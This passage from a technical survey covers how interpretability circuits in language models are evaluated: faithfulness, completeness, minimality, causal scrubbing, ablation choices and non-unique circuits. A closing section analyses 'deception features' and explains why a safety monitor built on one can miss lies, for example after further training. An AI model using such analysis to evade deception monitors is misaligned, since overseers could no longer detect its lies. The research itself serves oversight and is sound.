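A simpler circuit was more faithful than the larger one. Its 13 heads were the same Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Previous Token Heads, plus two induction heads and two Duplicate Token Heads, but it had no Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, probably because these two main omissions offset each other, since leaving out the backups lowers the score and leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads raises it. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that the simpler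 circuit was incomplete. But the greedy search, which was the hardest test, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a K for every head that made its removal change the score by at least 1 percent of 3.56. These are the results for five of the heads:

| Head | Group | Score with the head | Score without it | Change as a share of 3.56 |
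|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The minimality criterion uses an absolute value, so a head can pass because removing it raises the score. This is expected for head 10.7, which opposes the answer, but stranger for head 9.6, which is supposed to write the answer. Removing 9.6 raised the score when the other two Name Mover Heads had already been removed. Its minimality result shows that the head affects the output, but is not evidence for the role that Wang and colleagues gave it.

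The minimality results list a score of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. If 2.62 is right, the circuit recovers 74 percent of the model's logit difference instead of 87 percent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### The same words for different tests

Many later papers use "completeness" for a much simpler experiment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two normalized scores, where ∅ stands for the model with every component under study ablated:

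- faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))
- completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.6, the model without the circuit 0.4 and the fully ablated model 0, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good.

This newer completeness score is a normalized version of the original test at a single subset, K = C. It directly measures whether the model depends on the circuit, and it takes only one ablation. But it can't detect the missing B in the example with S, N and B, because ablating the whole circuit also removes S. It probably also misses the backup heads left out of the simpler IOI circuit. Some of these heads behave much like Name Mover Heads, so they presumably also depend on the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads. Ablating the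 whole circuit would then disable the backups too.

Arora and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to score close to 1 on faithfulness and close to 0 on completeness in tests on sentences that weren't used to select the neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the same kind of scores and reports a circuit of only 11 neurons with faithfulness 0.95 and completeness 0.2. Neither result would establish completeness under the original definition, because neither study tested the circuit's smaller subsets.

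Other papers call the same experiment a necessity test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels it "necessity (completeness)" and measures minimality as the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. This share measures the circuit's size but not whether the circuit needs all of its connections, so it doesn't replace the original criterion.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the terms "necessity" and "comprehensiveness". Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in four models, although the circuits that could reproduce the behavior were often large. The paper describes these connections as a compact necessary core, which is reasonable if "core" means only that the behavior depends on them. A long chain would also have a small necessary set and a large sufficient set, because cutting one link stops it from working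 but running it takes every link.

Normalized faithfulness is also flawed, because it can go above 1 or below 0. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about marketing. Each run's score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on a corrupted version, which served as the baseline in place of F(∅). A circuit scored 0.10, giving it a normalized faithfulness of 2.15. But the circuit favored the right answer and the model didn't, so the circuit wasn't reproducing the model's behavior.

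Their alternative penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model as much as for doing worse:

- bounded faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(baseline)|, or 0 if the result is negative

The marketing circuit scores 0 on this measure. Like Wang and colleagues' original formula, it treats any departure from the model as a failure.

### Causal scrubbing

All these tests check which components matter, but not what those components compute. Someone could list the right 26 heads, give a false account of what each one does, and get the same scores. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing the account as well.

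Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher claims that component A represents whether the first number is above 3, that component B does the same for the second number, and that component C is irrelevant. If this is right, many activations should be interchangeable. To test it, the researcher:

1. picks an input, such as (5, 6, 7)
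2. replaces A's activation with its activation on a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4)
3. replaces B's activation with its activation on another random input whose second number is also above 3
4. replaces C's activation with its activation on any random input
5. checks whether the network still answers correctly.

The full method works backward from the output and makes such replacements at every step in a single run. For example, if A is supposed to depend only on the first number, the other two numbers that reach A also come from random inputs. Redwood Research resampled real activations instead of inserting zeros or averages because the claim being tested is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it.

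A high score shows that the information named in the hypothesis is enough for the behavior. Redwood Research set 100 percent as the network's normal performance and 0 percent as its performance with randomly shuffled labels. They tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Testing the first claim with each of the other two in turn gave 88 and 84 percent, and testing all three together gave 72 percent. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

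They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. In this account, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. The account recovered 35 percent of the performance. After they revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and made some other changes, the figure rose to 86 percent.

Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong hypothesis. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that omits components that oppose the behavior, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Scrambling those components may improve performance and hide the effect of other omissions. The simpler IOI circuit seems to have benefited from the same kind of cancellation.

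It isn't clear how high a score an explanation needs. A researcher who helped develop the method later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the percentages. They proposed judging an explanation by its uses, such as helping researchers write prompts that make the model err. Wang and colleagues had tried this on a small scale. Their circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence that repeated the already duplicated name had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

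Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it is awkward to implement and tends to make explanations look bad. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) is typical. It credits causal scrubbing as an inspiration but instead mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and checks that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance. It leaves full causal scrubbing to future work.

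### A circuit for in-context learning

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied all three of Wang and colleagues' terms to a much larger circuit. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their experiments, each example is a sentence followed by an arbitrary label. If complaints are labeled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo", for instance, the model should answer "bar" when given a new complaint.

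They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 attention heads, and found that it treats the labels in the prompt as a kind of lookup table:

- About 20 writer heads copy the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of its label.
- Two query heads work out the class of the new sentence.
- About 90 reader heads find the labels whose stored class matches and copy them to the end of the prompt. Copier heads in the last six layers then help turn this into an answer.
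- Sixteen heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, which helps switch the readers on.
- Twenty-four brake heads push against the most recent label, much as Negative Name Mover Heads push against a name.

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept a set of heads and replaced every other head's output at the last token with its output on another prompt that used the same two labels. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model looks up a label but not how it builds the table. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

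| Heads kept at the last token | Margin with labels like "foo" and "bar" | Margin with labels like "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the full model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 percent of the margin, but the table gives 49 and 59 percent. When they inserted average outputs instead, the figures were 60 and 77 percent.

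A mistake in Gao and Gao's first version of the test had made the result look much better. The replacement outputs came from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so these outputs carried helpful information about the answer. With "foo" and "bar", the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49. After Gao and Gao corrected the mistake, the heads fell short of the full model by 0.28.

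The other 110 heads came from tests on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". Adding them raised the circuit's margin to more than twice the full model's. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads in those layers no longer reduces performance.

However, the larger circuit is *less* faithful by Wang and colleagues' definition. It misses the full model's margin by 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the 79 heads. With the margin for no heads as the baseline, its bounded faithfulness would be 0 for both kinds of label, compared with 0.59 and 0.51 for the smaller circuit. The margin overshoots because many of the omitted heads reduce it, so a complete explanation of the margin would have to include them. The 189 heads are a good account only of what pushes the model toward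 the right answer.

The larger circuit passes the newer completeness test. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, ablating the circuit's 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 for one kind of label and 1.00 for the other, while ablating every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. The completeness score is therefore about 0, which is ideal, even though the circuit's margin is well above the model's.

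### Minimality when many heads share the work

Gao and Gao say that their circuit differs from a sparse one in minimality. No single reader head is necessary. Ablating the most important reader lowers the margin by 0.09, while ablating 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74. Ablating 20 random heads from the same layers has almost no effect.

Their explanation is that each head's output is too weak. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires contributions from at least seven heads. The contributions add up, unlike in an OR circuit, and losing one of them makes little difference.

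But this doesn't show that the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' criterion, which only requires each head to make a difference after *some* set of other heads has been removed. Gao and Gao acknowledge that they didn't run this test. The threshold for IOI was also very low, at 1 percent. A drop of 0.09 is about 7 percent of a margin of 1.3, so the strongest reader would pass even with every other head intact. The 110 added heads are a harder case because, with arbitrary labels, each barely matters alone, yet adding them all raised the circuit's margin from 0.27 to 1.44 in one condition and from 0.67 to 2.40 in the other.

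Weak outputs are also only part of the explanation. Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 main readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 with one kind of label and 0.50 with the other. If weak outputs were the only problem, amplifying the remaining three readers should have made up for the loss. Multiplying their outputs by four still left the margin 0.46 and 0.44 below normal, and multiplying them by eight made it worse. The ablated readers evidently supply information that these three lack.

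Gao and Gao recommend that researchers say, for each step of a mechanism, whether a few heads perform it or many heads share it. For a shared step, they describe the direction in activation space that the whole group reads or writes, and check that this direction matters more than random directions.

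## How far a circuit's verdict depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. In 2024, Miller and colleagues varied these choices without changing the circuit or the model, and got scores ranging from below 0 to above 100 percent.

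### One circuit, many scores

| Choice | Original version | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts to cut | whole heads | single connections between components | much higher |
| Inserted value | average over three-name sentences | value from one three-name sentence | lower |
| Token positions | specified for each head | ignored | lower |
| Sentences in the average | about seven per template | more | higher |
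| Order of calculation | average the logit differences, then take a percentage | take a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

Cutting connections is the stricter test, because it also removes links between the circuit's heads that aren't part of the circuit. With specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100 percent, although one would expect a stricter test to lower it, presumably because some of the removed links work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues find this result worrying because this version most directly tests the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of connections and positions.

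The order of calculation matters because the circuit's performance varies widely between prompts. If the model's logit difference on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000 percent of it. Miller and colleagues found outliers this large, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

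The inserted value can decide whether a circuit works at all. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. If they replaced every component's output with an average, the model got about a third of the answers right, as guessing would. If they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because the inserted values pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero in this second test, but did far better with averages. (The researchers who found it wanted only to locate where recall happens, so this doesn't refute them.)

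Even a network with a known program may have no single correct circuit. One small transformer built with Tracr calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions to an attention head. Positions are the same on every prompt, so inserting a value from another prompt changes nothing, but inserting zeros breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on which value the ablation inserts.

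An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods was misleading because it mixed two tests. The methods searched for circuits by inserting values from other prompts, but they were scored against a reference circuit made up of the connections that matter under zero ablation. After Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit and adapted two of the methods to cut single connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

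Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." Researchers should replace ablated activations with zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with averages if they take it as given that a name comes next and want to know how the model picks the right one.

### Twenty circuits for one task

Different circuits can also pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find as many as they could for IOI in GPT-2 small. Their search gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections an adjustable score and uses gradient descent to minimize a sum of four penalties:

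- the kept connections do the task badly on their own
- the remaining connections still do it well
- the circuit is large
- the circuit reuses connections from circuits already found.

They replaced everything that the removed connections carried with zeros. Two of the resulting circuits did the task perfectly:

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
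| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The two circuits share 96 connections, 4.1 percent of those that appear in either. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5 to 11 percent, and each circuit was at least 91 percent accurate. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, unlike backups that take over only when something fails.

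The results are convincing evidence that circuits are not unique, but weaker evidence that they are separate mechanisms. If circuit B were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task without circuit A, because nearly all of B remains. Instead, the model does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with B.

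Two circuits with no components in common can each be both sufficient and necessary, even in a model that only adds numbers. Suppose a model's score is the sum of four contributions: +3 from P, +2 from Q, +1 from R and −3 from N. The total is 3. P alone also gives 3, as do Q and R together, so each circuit is sufficient. Removing P leaves 0, and so does removing both Q and R, so each circuit is also necessary.

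There is also evidence that the circuits share a common core. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search 20 times, and only 11 of the 7,382 connections used by any of the circuits appeared in all of them. They count this as evidence against a core, but if each circuit's roughly 930 connections had been chosen at random, almost certainly none would have appeared in all 20. The search also penalized reusing connections, which made overlap less likely. The 11 shared connections do the task on their own with more than 90 percent accuracy.

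Three of these connections are enough for 86.7 percent. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover Head, which normally lowers the score of the right answer. A likely explanation is that, with its other inputs set to zero, the head has no information to direct its attention, so it attends evenly to the whole sentence. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much, and the model chooses "Mary". If so, the three-connection circuit solves the task by a shortcut that the intact model doesn't rely on.

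Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31 percent. This is strange for a chain, where one cut should do about as much damage as two. Without all three connections, the search found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80 percent accuracy. It succeeded when they split the task by the order of the names and searched separately for each order. Whether the core is necessary therefore depends on which prompts count as one task.

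### Different connections, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what differences between circuits mean. Its task is to continue a repeated sequence of words: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times for each combination of these five conditions and five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time, replaces each connection's value with one from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if this makes little difference.

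In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 percent of the connections found in either, and two from the same band shared only 39 percent. Searching again with new words of the same kind therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five bands and added those found in only one band. If these extra connections handled rare words, for example, they should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the benefit to the original band.

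The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer memorized in training, with the first token determining which applied. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for different rules shared 21 percent of their connections, compared with 79 percent for repeated searches on the same rule. Parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

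This study also compared cutting components with cutting connections. The researchers kept either the connections common to all conditions or every output of any component that had at least one such connection. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second, looser test, but in the IOI circuit the stricter test gave the higher score. So a score for whole components isn't a reliable estimate of the score for the connections between them.

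### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies, which share an author (Jingcheng Niu), agree that a search returns one of many possible circuits, and that nobody should call it *the* mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that circuits with different connections are different mechanisms, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats them as different samples of one computation. It says that its results fit a model with several independent pathways but do not establish one, which would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

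Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it went through the heads. When ACDC replaced the values of removed connections with values from other prompts, the circuits shared 174 of the 608 connections used by any of them, or 29 percent. When it replaced them with zeros, the circuits shared 302 of 6,951, or 4 percent. The goal of the search had a similar effect. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34 percent when circuits had to match the model's predictions for every token, but by 6 percent when they only had to get the task right.

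Circuits therefore agree more when the test keeps the model closer to its normal state or requires them to reproduce more of its behavior. When the test sets the rest of the network to zero, a search can find combinations of connections that give the right answer in a way the intact model never does. The three-connection circuit is probably one of these. For this reason, the many circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are better evidence of what parts of GPT-2 small can do than of how the whole model does the task.

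But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests a case where there was little reason to expect different mechanisms, since copying a word takes the same steps whether the word is rare or common. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave similar results, but it also varied only word frequency.

### A circuit for one wording can fail on another

Changing the form of the prompt has a larger effect. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two, the passive voice instead of the active, or single letters instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5 percent of the model's connections and tested it on related variants of the same task. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

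| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last task is almost the same as the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and every circuit transferred. In IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, none of them in GPT-2 small. The two studies are compatible because copying seems to rely on one mechanism across many prompts, while IOI may not.

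Most of the failures don't show that the mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the other variant's circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain, so some failures may be small, though others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, one mechanism may include the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

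High faithfulness doesn't reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues combined addition and object-finding prompts in one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on finding objects |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Finding objects | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit does both tasks well because it contains parts of the other two circuits. All but 2 percent of its connections appear in at least one of them. Someone who knew only its scores could easily mistake it for one general mechanism.

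Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter on each one before searching for circuits. This put the two variants in different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of the seven, the circuits found for the groups also clearly worked on different variants. Random groups separated the variants in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping did not consistently reveal more than random splits.

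### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A circuit that does a task well on its own may not be the best one to remove in order to stop the behavior. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in their study of the JuntaLearner search method, used the normalized faithfulness score to judge how well circuits work alone and introduced two scores, kill and net, to judge what removing them does. Let Y(normal) be the intact model's average logit difference, and let Y(circuit) and Y(all) be the averages after noising the circuit's heads or every head:

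- kill = (Y(normal) − Y(circuit)) / (Y(normal) − Y(all))
- net = kill on the intended task, capped at 1, minus average kill on other tasks, counting negative values as 0.

Suppose the model scores 4 normally, 0 with every head noised and 1 with the circuit noised. Kill is then 0.75. If noising the same heads gives kill scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks, the average harm is 0.1 and net is 0.65. Negative scores count as 0 in this average so that improving one task can't hide harm to another.

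Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested methods for ranking attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built circuits of different sizes from each ranking and averaged their scores, weighting small circuits more heavily.

| Method of ranking heads | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net for any task and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
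| Noising effect of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

MAttr and JuntaLearner are almost equally good at finding circuits that work alone, but JuntaLearner is better at finding circuits whose removal stops the behavior. This is because MAttr learns by noising everything outside a candidate circuit, the test for faithfulness, while JuntaLearner learns by noising the circuit itself, the test for kill. Across the 15 combinations of task and model, MAttr had higher faithfulness in 8, and JuntaLearner had a higher kill score in 12 and a higher net score in 13.

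In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative for three. It tended to choose the same heads for every task, so removing them harmed other tasks more than the intended one.

JuntaLearner's average advantage over noising one head at a time is tiny, but its worst net score is better. It is also faster on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for the one-at-a-time method.

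The method of averaging over circuit sizes can also change which ranking of components scores higher. In one example from Qwen3-1.7B, small circuits built from one ranking already did the task. Circuits built from a second ranking did nothing until they contained about 1 percent of the model's components, but the larger ones outperformed the full model. The second ranking scored higher on an ordinary average, 1.01 to 0.94. The first scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59, on the average that gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for outperforming the full model.

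### Searching with both tests

Backups are one reason why the best circuit to keep differs from the best circuit to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this with logic gates. Suppose a model adds the output of an AND gate, with inputs A₁ and A₂, to the output of an OR gate, with inputs A₃ and A₄. The smallest circuit that does the task alone contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behavior contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. A complete description of the mechanism includes all four inputs.

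Most search methods use only noising, so they tend to miss part of each OR gate. Methods such as ACDC remove connections one at a time. If A₃ is removed first, there is no effect, because A₄ still works, so the method discards A₃ and then has to keep A₄. If it had started with A₄, it would have kept A₃ instead. OR gates therefore cause some of the variation between circuits from repeated searches. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately can miss both inputs.

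Chen, Yang and colleagues add a denoising test to the search. The circuit then has to meet two conditions:

- on the clean prompt, corrupting everything outside the circuit changes the output as little as possible
- on the corrupted prompt, restoring everything outside the circuit changes the output as little as possible.

A circuit that contains A₃ but not A₄ fails the second condition, because restoring A₄ turns the OR gate back on.

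They added this test to three search methods and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a circuit found with both tests did noticeably more damage than removing one found by noising alone. Repeated searches also agreed more. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 22 with ACDC and by about 90 with Edge Pruning. Circuits found with both tests were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and more faithful than those found by denoising alone.

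Running the two searches separately also shows how connections work together. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both have effects that add. In IOI, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from groups of heads with different functions, while the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from the same group, as expected if OR gates connect backups. But the classification works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the denoising search left out, which will look like parts of AND gates.

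Vaidyanathan and colleagues, however, found that JuntaLearner did at least as well when trained on noising alone as on noising and denoising together. This is probably because JuntaLearner removes heads in sets, which already exposes many backups. Combining the tests is therefore most useful for methods that examine one connection at a time. Even combined, the tests can miss a backup that is inactive until the main component fails, because it passes neither.

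### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness of 87 percent means little without a standard of comparison. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for circuits. Three of them set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence: on a given prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining model has no statistical relation to that of the full model.
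- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The circuit passes the first if it does the task better than most of them, and the second if removing it does more damage than removing a random one.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Those built into a network by a compiler met the ideal standard, while those found in trained models met it to varying degrees. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

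A circuit can pass the equivalence test without reproducing the model's behavior on any prompt, if it greatly outperforms the model on half the prompts and falls far short on the other half. The lenient tests can be too easy to pass. Each of the 75 circuits for copying words outperformed all 100 random circuits of the same size, but randomly chosen connections rarely form a useful path from input to output.

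### Four grades of minimality

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but the word can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, a circuit that does the task is:

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component that it can't do without
- locally minimal if it can't do without any single component
- subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed, however large
- cardinally minimal if no other circuit that does the task is smaller.

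The model that adds P (+3), Q (+2), R (+1) and N (−3) illustrates all four. Here it also has an idle component Z that contributes 0, and a circuit does the task if its score equals the model's score of 3.

| Circuit | Highest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P and Z | quasi-minimal | it needs P but not Z |
| P, Q, R and N | locally minimal | removing any one changes the score, but removing Q, R and N together doesn't |
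| Q and R | subset-minimal | it needs both, but P alone is smaller |
| P | cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit exists |

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit in GPT-2 small takes at most eight tests. The researcher lists the model's 144 attention heads in any order. The full set does the task and the empty set doesn't, so adding the heads in that order must at some point turn a failing set into a working one. Repeatedly halving the list finds a head that does this. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to 10,440 tests, because the researcher starts again after removing each head that the circuit can do without.

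Subset-minimality is much harder to check when components can cancel each other, as Q, R and N do, because a researcher may have to test every group. If adding a component never stops a circuit from working, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, because any group that could be removed would contain a component that could be removed on its own. The researcher then only has to test components one at a time.

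Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even without cancellation. Suppose a behavior requires many conditions, and each component meets some of them. The smallest sufficient circuit is then the smallest group of components that together meet every condition. Finding it is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If any one of many chains of components can produce the behavior, the smallest set whose removal stops it must include a component from every chain, and finding that set is also NP-hard.

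In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many questions about circuits in simple neural networks are intractable, some even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would do. These results concern the worst case, so a search may still do well on a particular model, but it generally can't show that no smaller circuit exists. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite the computation needed to test combinations as a reason to look for OR gates by denoising instead.

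Research from February 2026 replaced sampled tests with proofs. It uses neural network verification, which calculates limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. This can prove that a circuit matches the full model on every input within a small distance of a given one, or that the circuit still works when the other components' outputs are replaced with any values within set limits.

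The second guarantee also makes it easier to find a minimal circuit. If a circuit works for every permitted value of the other components, it will still work when one of them gets its normal output back, provided that output is also permitted. Adding components then can't break the circuit, so removing components one at a time is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit.

So far, these proofs cover image classifiers that are tiny compared with modern language models. They also hold only for the chosen range of inputs and replacement values, so the researcher still has to decide which ablation fits the question.

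## Claims about deception: which test supports which claim

Researchers who report a "deception feature" in a language model may be making any of four claims about it. The feature can be a direction in activation space or an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The table lists each claim, an experiment that tests it, and a result that would refute it.

| Claim | Experiment | Refuting result |
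|---|---|---|
| Reading: the feature is active when the model deceives | record the feature on lies and on similar honest answers | it is quiet on many lies, or just as active on the honest answers |
| Sufficiency: activating the feature makes the model deceive | steer with it on prompts that the model answers honestly | the model stays honest or writes nonsense, or random vectors work as well |
| Necessity: suppressing the feature stops deception | project it out on prompts where the model lies | the lies continue |
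| All-clear: a quiet feature means no deception | search for lies of every kind while the feature is quiet | one such lie |

A safety monitor relies on the all-clear claim, which is the hardest to support. The claim covers every mechanism that could produce deception, including those nobody has thought to test, so no finite set of experiments can prove it. A developer can only estimate how many lies the monitor misses on a given kind of prompt.

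The all-clear claim can also be true when the necessity claim is false. Suppose every lie activates a feature that no later layer uses. Projecting the feature out would stop none of the lies, but a monitor on the feature would detect them all. However, since the lies don't depend on the feature, further training could remove it without stopping the lying, and the monitor would then miss the lies.

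The label "deception feature" suggests that the feature does more than activate on instances of deception. Ronge and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output.

### What the experiments count as deception

Researchers must decide which outputs are deceptive before they can test any of these claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists open questions behind detecting deception and lying from a model's internals, including what deception and lying are and whether current models have the mental states that lying requires.

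Experimenters avoid these questions by choosing a stand-in, such as a false answer given on instruction. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses games in which a program can check each statement against the facts. In one game, a guide who can see a whole maze directs an explorer who can't, and earns money for every instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that this rule also counts honest mistakes, so a feature that tracked confusion about mazes could be mistaken for a deception feature in that game.

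### Reading a lie from the activations

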